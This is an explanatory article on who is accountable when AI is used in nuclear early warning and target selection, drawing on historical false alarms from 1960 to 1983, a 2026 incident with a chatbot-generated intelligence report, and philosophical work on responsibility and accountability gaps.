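# Accountability for AI in nuclear threat detection and target selection

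## Which nuclear warning and targeting tasks can AI take on, and what is accountability for them?

Nuclear-armed states use satellites, radars, command posts and radio networks to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to their forces. Specialists call this system, including its people and procedures, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It has used computers since the 1950s. The United States military is now testing artificial intelligence (AI) for work close to two NC3 tasks, and American analysts expect China and Russia to do the same. One task is early warning, which means detecting a missile launch and assessing it before impact. The other is target selection, which means finding, identifying, ranking and assigning the objects that a strike would hit.

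Early warning and targeting can both produce false positives, which are reports of an attack or a valid target where there is none. Either error could kill a great many people, and it is often unclear who would be accountable. There is no public record of modern AI causing a nuclear failure, so any analysis has to draw on how existing systems work, accidents with older machines, and conventional war. Most of the public detail is American.

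### From a satellite to the President

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces an imagined Russian first strike through the American system. Infrared satellites would probably detect the strike first, from the heat of the missiles' engines. Large radars in Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom, which cover the shortest routes over the pole, would then track the missiles. Under an American rule called dual phenomenology, at least two types of sensor that work on different physical principles must independently confirm a warning. For example, sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. The Department of Defense put the rule into guidance after false alarms in 1979 and 1980.

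Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) have traditionally judged whether warning signals amount to an attack, while a separate command prepares the nuclear forces. This separation is meant to make an automatic or accidental launch less likely. A series of scripted conferences over secure lines follows. Participants in the first assess the warning data. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, a missile attack conference brings in the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. A final conference oversees the sending of orders. The President, who alone can authorise nuclear use, picks from a set of strike options and proves his identity with a code. Crews then check the encrypted order, and no single person can carry it out.

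All of these steps have to fit into 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, or a few minutes if the missile comes from a nearby submarine. Hays gives only these totals, not the time for each step, which would vary with the attack. Every minute used to confirm the launch leaves less time for the conference and the President's decision.

Time is shortest under launch on warning, the practice of launching nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads land. A leader who does this must rely on the sensors and the people who interpret them, and nobody can recall a land-based missile in flight. Waiting for the first explosions would confirm a real attack or reveal a false alarm. The United States does not publish which course it would take. According to Hays, this ambiguity is deliberate, and U.S. plans contain elements of launching on warning, launching after the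 first detonations and riding out the whole attack.

### From an image to a strike plan

The targeting chain starts long before any crisis. Satellites and other intelligence sources produce images and intercepted signals, which analysts use to identify installations and enter their positions and functions in a database. Planners choose targets from the database, assign weapons to them and write the result into a plan. This is only an outline, because the contents of the nuclear databases and the rules for entering a target are secret. American doctrine does name the functions involved, and Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, lists five in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Two of them concern targets. "Situation monitoring" includes collecting and assessing information on possible targets, and "planning" covers both writing and modifying plans.

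Plans made in advance suit fixed targets. A missile silo will be in the same place next year, so several analysts can examine its entry in the plan, disagree about it and correct it. American planners have kept a library of prepared options since 1960, and the President would choose from the current version. Strategic Command also does what it calls adaptive nuclear planning, which produces new or altered options during a crisis.

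A missile on a truck is harder to target because its position in the database is useless once the truck drives off. Someone has to find it, identify it and pass on its location during the crisis, perhaps in less time than the launcher needs to move again. AI that searches images and sensor data quickly is most useful for this task, but people also have the least time to check its output. Shanahan regards the reliable tracking of mobile launchers and submerged submarines as especially destabilising. States count on those forces to survive a first strike and retaliate, so a government that believes its rival can locate them has a reason to fire first. Better tracking also makes counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces and the systems that command them, look more feasible.

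The table shows where software is already used in the warning and targeting chains and where AI is still being tested or proposed. It is based on Hays and Shanahan and on Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

| Task | Software already at work | AI under test or proposed | Part that remains with people |
|---|---|---|---|
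| Detecting a launch | Automatic recognition of infrared signatures; automatic filtering of radar returns | Machine learning that separates missiles from other objects | Operators interpret the warning |
| Cross-checking it | Data links between satellites and radars | Fusion of radar, satellite and intelligence data | Officers judge whether independent sensors agree |
| Conference and advice | Secure links between the participants | Models of escalation and of an opponent's reactions | Commanders and civilian leaders deliberate |
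| Finding targets | Object detection in surveillance data, in conventional operations | Continuous tracking of mobile launchers and submarines | Procedures for nuclear targets are secret |
| Planning a strike | A library of options made in advance | Help with adaptive planning and with damage assessment | The President chooses the option |
| Authorising and launching | Encrypted orders and electronic locks on weapons | Better authentication and detection of anomalies | The President authorises; at least two people carry out the order |

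### The case for fewer false alarms

Supporters of AI in early warning have a serious argument, since warning systems have raised false alarms without it. Agahi describes three ways AI could help. First, it could sort objects better. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Second, AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches. Third, it could look for odd patterns in sensor readings that reveal a broken sensor. This would matter a good deal, because technical failures caused several past false alarms.

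Hays adds that if AI made the warning data clearer sooner, the conferences could last longer and include more people. On this view, faster AI gives people more time to think, provided that they use the minutes it saves to deliberate and not to speed up the launch procedure.

The safety gain from better warning software depends on whether the sensors remain independent. In an invented example, satellites register 1,000 ambiguous events a year, and the software wrongly classes one in a thousand of them as a missile, producing one false alarm a year. If the radar software errs just as rarely, and for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong about the same event once in a thousand years. A single AI system then replaces both programs. It is ten times as accurate on each stream of data, but one in ten of its satellite errors comes with the same error on the radar side. Satellite false alarms fall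 to one a decade, but joint false alarms rise to one a century, ten times the earlier rate, because the errors on the two sensors now partly share a cause.

The example does not show that real fusion software has this fault, but it does show that accuracy figures for a single sensor cannot settle the matter, so Hays wants fusion algorithms to preserve corroboration from independent sources. He also raises the open question of how much weight to give data from satellites that lack formal nuclear certification, a rigorous process to ensure that they perform exactly as intended. The present infrared satellites went through this process, but the military is now adding larger numbers of cheaper satellites, some of which may contribute to warning without having done so.

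A system may correctly detect a rocket launch without establishing whether it is an attack, a test or a satellite launch. Better detection does not remove this limit because, as Agahi points out, the answer depends on political and military context, which an AI system may lack.

### Systems that advise and systems that act

A decision-support system gives an assessment or recommendation to a person who formally decides, while other systems carry out an action themselves. Nearly all public promises about nuclear AI rely on this distinction, which is easy to define but harder to apply to a real product.

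In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited proposals for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the software is to combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports and issue alerts with a confidence score. It should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts are to serve three kinds of workflow. As the terms are normally used in the field, an "analyst-in-the-loop" workflow does nothing until a person approves it, while a "human-on-the-loop" workflow runs unless a person stops it. The third kind is automated, so the software must also pass its results directly to other machines. Depending on how the user sets it up, the same alert could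 inform a person's decision in one command post and trigger an action automatically in another.

The project concerns missile defence and threats in space. Military Times discusses it in the context of the shortage of interceptors in the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and does not connect the software to a nuclear launch decision. Agahi still treats it as relevant to early warning, which is reasonable because both tasks begin with deciding whether an object detected by a sensor is a missile.

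AI that only gives advice can also be dangerous. Hays sorts possible uses of AI in NC3 by risk. Predictive maintenance, equipment diagnostics and training simulators are low risk. Help with targeting is in the middle group, along with software that prioritises information for commanders, because it may bias decisions. The high-risk group includes strikes without human authorisation, but also crisis advice that people treat as authoritative because they have no time to question it. The formal division between advising and acting is therefore a poor guide to which uses are safe, especially given automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it.

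### What the public record shows for 2025 and 2026

Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Hays reported in January 2026 that Strategic Command had begun to explore how AI could speed up human decisions, but that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to place it at the critical decision points of NC3. In June 2026 the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp revisited their two-year-old article on the subject for War on the Rocks, an online defence publication. They judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, but mentioned continuing work on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3.

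These assessments agree with one another and were written by people who know the field. But they rely on public evidence about secret government programmes, and the lack of a decision to adopt AI offers less assurance than a decision not to adopt it. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published the same month, is more alarming. It cites government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements to argue that AI is entering "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop a missile before it takes off. The article claims that AI helps these operations predict launches and identify what to disable beforehand. The piece is polemical and presents its conclusion as something the documents suggest.

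The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the answer depends largely on where one draws the boundary of NC3. A programme that predicts launches may count as intelligence or missile defence and so be left out of an inventory of nuclear systems. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that even the fullest official descriptions omit a "staggering number" of other sensors and networks that feed or could feed into them. He thinks AI is almost certain to spread into these neighbouring systems. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a similar danger. Military AI outside the nuclear systems can shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and opaque recommendations can bias a leader towards acting.

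An incident from the spring of 2026 closely fits this description. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynetnews' account of CNN's findings, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified the material. The analyst had then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report, and sent it out.

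The story depends on unnamed sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes well beyond the story by suggesting that the episode could have led to human extinction, since a boarding at sea is many steps away from a nuclear exchange. The episode matters more because no AI system belonged to the formal chain of decision, and the officers who prepared the operation apparently did not know at first that one had shaped their information. Shanahan had warned of exactly this some months before and asked leaders to require explicit disclosure of generative AI in any assessment that supports nuclear options.

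The American directives on certifying nuclear command systems are secret, as are the details of the modern electronic locks on warheads. Outsiders know even less about other nuclear-armed states, although Shanahan thinks the line between nuclear and conventional systems is even more blurred in some of them. Governments do say openly that people will decide. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans", and China and the United States had agreed on human control of nuclear use in November 2024. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* observes that states have no common definition of such control. In his statement, Cotton also did not specify which humans he meant or what their accountability would consist of.

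### Responsibility and accountability

If a school bus's brakes fail on a hill and several children are hurt, people will ask who was responsible. "Responsible" has at least four meanings.

*Causal responsibility* is a contribution to the outcome. In a bus crash, the worn brake pad has it, and so does the driver who took the steep road. *Role responsibility* is a duty that comes with a job. The depot's mechanic has to inspect the brakes, whether or not anything ever goes wrong. *Moral responsibility* means deserving blame or praise, which usually requires enough control over the outcome and enough knowledge of what one was doing. A mechanic who skipped the inspection to go home early deserves blame, but one who inspected the brakes carefully and missed a flaw that nobody could have seen does not. *Legal responsibility* is whatever the law attaches to the event, such as punishment or a duty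 to pay. The bus company may owe compensation for its mechanic's negligence even if its directors did nothing wrong.

*Accountability* is a relation between people in which one has an obligation to explain their conduct to another, who can judge the explanation and impose consequences. For example, a depot manager is accountable to a transport authority if it can summon the manager, demand the inspection log and withdraw the company's licence. Accountability is different from blame, since the manager may have done nothing wrong, and a mechanic who neglects his work by going home early is to blame even if no one ever questions him.

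Two kinds of failure follow from this, and they need different remedies. Suppose first that the depot has replaced manual inspection with software that predicts brake wear from sensors. The makers tested it as well as anyone knew how, the regulator approved it and the mechanic followed the instructions, but the software passed a bad brake for a reason nobody could have foreseen. The injuries seem to warrant blame, yet no person or group deserves it. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*. They disagree about whether it ever occurs, since a closer look at the decision to buy the software may well show that somebody was at fault.

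In the other case, the mechanic did skip the inspection, but the log has vanished and no authority has the power to investigate. This is an *accountability gap*, which means that in practice nobody can be made to answer for the failure, whether or not someone is morally to blame. Better records and a stronger regulator would help to close it. They would not close a responsibility gap, because an inquiry cannot find fault where there is none. A rule that the depot manager must answer for every brake failure would give the parents someone to question, but it would not settle whether the manager deserves blame.

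In the case of the Chinese ship, an analyst who circulated a chatbot's conclusion as an official report is plausibly morally responsible, and those who supplied the tool without requiring any disclosure may be too. Accountability is less certain because it depends on whether the military investigates and whether anyone outside it can see the results. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The obstacles are greater in NC3. Hays names proprietary software and excessive compartmentalisation, the practice of splitting secret information among people who may not share it, as barriers to accountability. If an engineer tested a warning system carelessly, an outside inquiry might never get the documents it needed to establish that.

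Holding someone accountable after a failure requires a court, a legislature or at least a superior officer to question them, and a large nuclear exchange might leave none of these. For the worst failures, then, whoever certifies, buys or relies on an AI system for nuclear warning or targeting would have to answer for it before any real warning occurs.

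## Who answered for past false alarms of nuclear attack?

Four false alarms between 1960 and 1983 are the best available evidence of who answers when a nuclear warning system fails, because a false alarm that stops short of a launch leaves witnesses, records and superiors who can ask questions. Investigators found at least a partial technical cause for each one. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged the 1983 alarm to be false, is the only person publicly known to have received a formal reprimand after any of them.

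### 1960: echoes from the Moon

On 5 October 1960 an early-warning radar in Greenland reported dozens of incoming Soviet missiles to NORAD. NORAD went to its highest level of alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, before officials worked out that the radar had picked up the Moon rising over Norway. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, also attributes the alarm to "echoes from the moon".

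A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. Equipment that matches the late echo to a recent pulse will place the Moon a few thousand kilometres away, where a missile might be.

In the familiar account, the decisive check came when Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made a Soviet attack that day improbable. The story comes from later retellings, not a published inquiry, so it is uncertain how long the doubt lasted.

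The usual accounts don't mention anyone being punished for the false alarm. US Army engineers had bounced radar signals off the Moon in 1946, so the radar's designers could in principle have foreseen the echo from the Moon. Whether they were careless depends on what the Air Force asked them to build and how they tested it.

### 1979: test data in a live system

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers showed a mass missile attack on North America. Ten fighters took off from three bases, and senior officers joined a threat assessment conference, the last step before a conference that would include the President. Staff at the warning centre contacted the radar sites, which were detecting no missiles. According to Gulf News, the concern lasted six minutes. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, notes that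 the officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

Popular accounts blame one person's error but disagree about who made it. The Union says a technician mistakenly put a training tape into a NORAD computer. UPI (2019) blames a lieutenant colonel who had access to the wrong machine and loaded a war-games tape.

NORAD set up a review board, similar to those that investigate aircraft accidents, which tested the equipment until February 1980. In his covering letter to the head of the Air Force, NORAD's commander, Lieutenant General James Hartinger (1980), wrote that the board could not reproduce the exact failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether the cause was "human error, computer error or a combination of both", and said that NORAD had introduced safeguards against a repetition whatever the cause.

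The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, also blamed no individual. Its report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that test data had inadvertently entered the computers handling live warnings. The report traced the alarms of 1979 and 1980 to procedural errors and insufficient software checks, and judged both preventable. NORAD later spent $16 million on a separate test facility so that it would not need to test software on the live system.

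This finding shifts attention from whoever loaded the data to the people who allowed testing on live warning computers. GAO had already criticised the computer programme, and in September 1979, two months before the alarm, the Air Force accepted what GAO called a deficient system. Hartinger's letter shows that a commander can account for a failure and change procedures without knowing who was at fault. It also shows that the story of the wrong tape is more definite than the investigation it supposedly rests on.

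### 1980: one faulty chip

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), is the fullest account.

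Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines, so that they could escape if the attack was real. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon the Pentagon's command centre received another warning, this time of missiles launched from submarines.

Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the sequence of launches made no sense as an attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, which automatically set other preparations in motion. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing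 was coming.

The Secretary of Defense told President Carter in a memo, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), that the incident had lasted about 30 minutes and that the same component had caused a six-second false warning on 28 May, which the staff recognised at once. The public learned of the May alarm only decades later, when the memo was declassified and the Archive published it in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

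The component was a multiplexer, a device that assembled messages for transmission. To test the lines, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its staff saw nothing wrong while the other posts saw warnings of an attack.

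Engineers then added software to detect a repeat of the error and ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June they reproduced it, and the false warning again reached Strategic Air Command, whose crews again started their engines. The new software did not identify the error immediately. According to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, officers resolved this second alarm without a threat assessment conference.

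The night-time alarm may have helped to confuse popular histories, which often say that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, learned of the supposed November 1979 attack from a call at three in the morning. The November alarm came in the daytime. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* documents another early-morning false alarm, about a single missile from a submarine off Oregon.

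Specialists at several companies and laboratories examined the chip, and some of them ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause of the failure. Ford Aerospace, one of the contractors, confirmed that the chip was at fault. But the chip was responsible only as a cause. People had chosen a test message that one bad component could turn into an attack warning, and had approved a system that did not check outgoing messages. Neither Hart and Goldwater nor GAO named those people.

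Both inquiries criticised institutions, but they disagreed about which. Hart and Goldwater objected to procurement rules that made the military buy warning computers the same way it bought payroll computers. An upgrade typically took five to seven years, by which time most of the equipment was out of date. They asked Congress to exempt the warning system from these rules. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused the computer programme's problems. It blamed scattered management and a 1970 decision that forced NORAD to use a standard military computer despite its protests.

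The procurement rules came from the Brooks Act, named after Congressman Jack Brooks, who had also requested GAO's review. GAO's conclusion therefore suited him, although GAO had already criticised the programme's management in 1978. At one point the work involved eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, and only one of the offices was at NORAD. NORAD's commander had asked three times, without success, for the programme office to move close to his headquarters. In 1977 an Air Force review group recommended a single contracting manager, but the division in charge of most of the contracts rejected the idea.

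This is the *problem of many hands*, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people each contribute a small part to an outcome. Here it is also uncertain whether poor management contributed at all. Hart and Goldwater disliked that four commands shared management of the warning system, but found no evidence that this had contributed to the June alarms. GAO attributed delays and poor performance to scattered management, but not the alarms. An official who had managed the programme badly could fairly say that nobody had linked his decisions to the faulty chip.

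### 1983: the officer who was right

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a satellite warning centre near Moscow reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, and relations with Washington were very tense. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the warning was a false alarm.

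Stanislav Petrov explained his reasoning to David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999 and to the BBC in 2013. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the warning system, which he thought the military had rushed into service. Radar operators saw nothing, but procedure required him to rely on the computer. He decided in about five minutes that the alarm was false, though he put the odds at roughly even. He knew he was right only after 23 minutes, when no missile had landed. Investigators later found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile engine flames.

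By Petrov's account, a senior general first praised him and promised a reward. Instead, he received an official reprimand for failing to fill in the log during the alarm. Petrov replied that he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He thought he was denied the reward because honouring him for distrusting the system would have forced his superiors to punish the influential people who had built it. He moved to a less sensitive post and retired early, but he denied the common claim that the army had forced him out. Much of this rests only on what Petrov said years later.

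Petrov's job was to assess a warning and report it, and he had no authority to launch anything. Many popular accounts still credit him with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch required confirmation from several systems. Russia had an obvious interest in presenting its controls as safe, but the description fits Petrov's role. He declined to endorse a false warning to his superiors, and nobody can establish what they would have done if he had confirmed it.

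### Did the organisations learn?

Petrov's reprimand closely fits an argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan's study of accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. The leaders of an organisation that has had an accident usually have some say in how it is explained. The causes are often ambiguous, and operator error is the most convenient explanation because it doesn't implicate the design or the people who approved it. The organisation can then discipline or retrain someone and leave the system unchanged. Operators who expect blame have a reason to hide their mistakes, and secrecy keeps other units from hearing about them, so on this view an organisation can have many alarms and learn little from them.

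The American cases show learning more clearly than blame. The official reports of 1980 and 1981 did not blame operators for the alarms, and they led to changes. NORAD gave its test messages a different format and installed a display of outgoing data. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers.

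The false alarm of November 1979 showed that tests should be kept off the live system, but seven months later a test on that system sent bomber crews running to their aircraft. The separate test facility did not begin work until September 1980. GAO testified in 1985 that false events had continued. It also found no evidence that anyone was submitting the quarterly reports on the system's modernisation that Congress had recommended.

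Hart and Goldwater defended the opposing view, that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly" because people recognised the machine's mistake. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, likewise assured Carter, in a memo quoted by Time, that nobody would take an irreversible step because of ambiguous computer data. The record of alarms gives this view some support. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 147 conferences on detections of possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, and by October 1980 no alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference, which includes the President.

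These figures show that the checks coped with the errors that occurred, but they are weaker evidence about errors that look more like a real attack. The random twos of June 1980 produced an incoherent picture, which the sensors' direct feeds contradicted. The data of November 1979 simulated a coherent attack, so the officers depended much more on the radars. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data. They also found that NORAD had kept no records of equipment errors before June 1980, although its spokesmen guessed at two or three a year, so nobody could say how often the checks had been needed. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, found the "complacency" about false alerts disturbing.

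Both views can be true, because several layers of checks can stop a false alarm without the people who built or approved the faulty layer ever having to explain themselves. They may even be less likely to have to explain themselves when the checks work, since a false alarm that harms nobody creates little pressure to find out who was at fault.

### The attempt to put launch on warning before a court

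Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger to have a court rule on the danger in advance. He attached Hart and Goldwater's report to his complaint. An unofficial transcript of the Ninth Circuit appeal hearing, *Clifford Johnson, Plaintiff-Appellant v. Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-Appellee* (1985), records his argument that launch on warning was unconstitutional in peacetime because it took the power to declare war from Congress and delegated the President's power to wage war to a computer.

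The government's lawyer told the judges that the issue was whether a court should rule on launch on warning, not whether the idea was stupid. He argued that the Constitution leaves military and diplomatic affairs to the President and Congress, and that Congress was paying for the technology. One judge was not satisfied, and restated Johnson's theory as the claim that deciding to install an automatic system would itself be deciding to go to war, should the computer later report an attack. Such a system would be more automatic than anything the United States had acknowledged, and in some respects closer to Perimeter, the Soviet backup system for ordering retaliation.

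Johnson's case was weak on evidence. When a judge asked whether the capability already existed, his lawyer answered that the government was openly threatening it and that it was "certainly possible". She added that Johnson did not intend to call military witnesses to testify about their actual orders.

The trial court dismissed the suit in 1984 because it raised political issues that judges are not competent to decide. In November 1985 the appeal court upheld the dismissal for a different reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985). It found nothing to show that the government had officially adopted such a policy, and federal courts may not give advisory opinions.

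Johnson brought the issue to the same appeal court again. Judge Beezer's opinion (1988) in *Clifford J. Johnson, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-appellee* describes his claim that launch on warning relies on error-prone computers. This time the court probably decided the case on standing, the rule that a plaintiff must show an injury of their own. According to the legal website Syfert, a federal court in 2015 cited the ruling beside a case about nuclear testing whose plaintiffs lacked standing because they shared the alleged injury with "all mankind".

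By the autumn of 1979, the secret American war plan already included an option to launch under attack. William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, objected to it in a memo that the National Security Archive has published, because he thought the warning systems were not good enough. The option's existence would not have proved Johnson's case, since an option open to the President is neither a fixed policy nor a delegation to a computer. But it does show Johnson's difficulty, because the details a court would need were secret. A danger shared by everyone may also give no single person the right to sue.

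### Why it mattered that the faults could be found

Investigators could attribute each of the four alarms to something other than human judgement: an echo from the Moon, a set of test data, a chip, or sunlight on clouds. The American engineers who found the chip could make it fail again, so they knew which part to replace and which message to redesign. The 1979 case was harder because the board never reproduced the failure. But the board knew that simulated data had entered the live system, so NORAD could separate the two.

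None of these systems had learned its rules from data. An AI model that mistakes a cloud for a missile may have no faulty part to remove, because its behaviour can depend on a very large number of learned values. Investigators might still find the kind of image that causes the error, as they did in 1983, but be unable to explain why the model responds to it or what else would cause the same error.

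Finding the fault did not settle who should answer for it. The engineers identified the faulty chip down to its type number, but the public reports do not name the person who approved the message format that made the fault dangerous. To hold someone accountable, investigators would have needed a record of who made that decision, what they knew and which warnings they had received. They would need the same record for an AI system, which is much more complex.

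## Why does AI make a failure harder to trace to a person?

Engineers eventually traced NORAD's false alarms of June 1980 to a single chip. A learned model, which is software that derives its rules from examples, may have no single faulty part for an inquiry to find. The false-warning case, an invented example, shows the difficulty such an inquiry would face.

Two nuclear-armed states are in a crisis. One of them uses a learned model to combine data from infrared satellites and radars, and the model classifies the data as a missile attack with high confidence. An officer forwards the warning. The country's leader, with a few minutes to decide, orders retaliation. There was no attack. Enough of the government survives to hold an inquiry into who was responsible.

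No state has publicly acknowledged using such a system, but the idea has had official support. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that AI assist with early warning and with merging data from several sensors, partly to eliminate false detections (Tamburrini, 2023, *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*). The commission also wanted humans to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, as they do in the false-warning case.

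The table gives an illustrative division of the work. Real programmes would divide it differently.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known before the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's design, its training and later updates | Average error rates, but not how the model would treat this event |
| Data supplier | The recordings and simulated launches used in training | Which kinds of event were rare or missing |
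| Tester | The test cases and the standard for passing | How one version performed on those cases |
| Commander who approved the system | Whether to use it, where to set the alarm threshold and whether to require separate confirmation | The test results and their stated limits |
| Officer | Whether to forward the warning, and with what caveats | The confidence score, any sensor data on display and the political situation |
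| Leader | Whether to retaliate or wait | The advice given in those minutes, and the fact that earlier warnings had been false |
| State | Launch policy, funding and secrecy rules | Its own full history of false alarms |

Devitt (2022), writing about civilian harm in war, holds that people deserve blame only if they understood their situation, could intervene and were free to decide. Bad information excuses them unless they kept themselves ignorant. In the false-warning case, the developer could change the model but never saw the event that triggered the warning, and the officer who saw the warning could not change the model. The commander could have demanded better tests, and would have a weak excuse for not reading the results. Devitt expects society to punish the operators after such incidents, while the people who create, deploy and maintain the systems face little accountability.

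### More hands than before

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. The first is the problem of many hands, which NORAD's computer programme, with its eight contractors, had illustrated in the 1970s. The second is "bugs", because people treat software errors as unavoidable. The third is the computer as scapegoat, where people blame the computer instead of whoever was in charge of it. The fourth is ownership without liability, where companies claim ownership of software but refuse liability for the harm it does. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, examines how machine learning changes each barrier.

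All four are older than modern AI. Borning observed in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) that usually nobody understands the whole of a large computer system.

Machine learning involves more people and makes their contributions harder to separate. As Cooper and colleagues describe the process, one group turns a general aim into a task that a computer can learn, and chooses the data. Others choose a type of model, train many versions and keep the one that scores best on a measure they chose. Another group monitors how it performs in use. The groups may repeat the early stages several times, and they often start from a model that a different company trained for general purposes.

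The mistake in the false-warning case could therefore have been made when someone defined "attack", when the supplier simulated the launches or when the developer picked the best version. It could also have come from a general-purpose model whose makers never considered missile warning. Those makers may share the blame if they left the model's proper uses vague, but more of it falls on the developer if they warned against uses like this one.

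Newer systems may combine several AI agents, with the output of one becoming the input of the next, so an early error can grow before anyone notices it. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a synthesis of existing research, concludes that this complexity makes responsibility in defence systems difficult to trace.

Merging data can also hide a judgement that a person used to make openly. Borning describes how American commanders received four reports on 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising: unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports would trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The jets turned out to be a flock of swans, the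 fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

A commander could question the sender of each of these reports, and people saw a pattern in them. If software finds the pattern instead, an officer may receive a single alarm without learning that part of it is based on a sighting of swans. Designers can make the software display its inputs, but the officer then needs time to read them.

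### Accurate on average, wrong this time

Nissenbaum objected to "bugs" as an excuse because developers can avoid many software errors with enough care. The excuse is more plausible for a learned model, since some errors are normal in any statistical method. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a model that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. If it misses one patient's tumour, the developers can say they expected it to be wrong 6% of the time. If its accuracy falls well below 94%, they can call the decline a bug. Either answer lets them avoid explaining the harm to a particular patient.

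A test of a warning model has the same limitation. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, point out that a model's measured accuracy does not predict whether a particular output will be correct. A test might show that the model misclassifies about 100 of every 100,000 harmless events, but not which event it will misclassify next. The developer in the false-warning case could foresee false alarms, but not that this event would cause one. Theories of blame differ on whether that general knowledge is enough to blame the developer.

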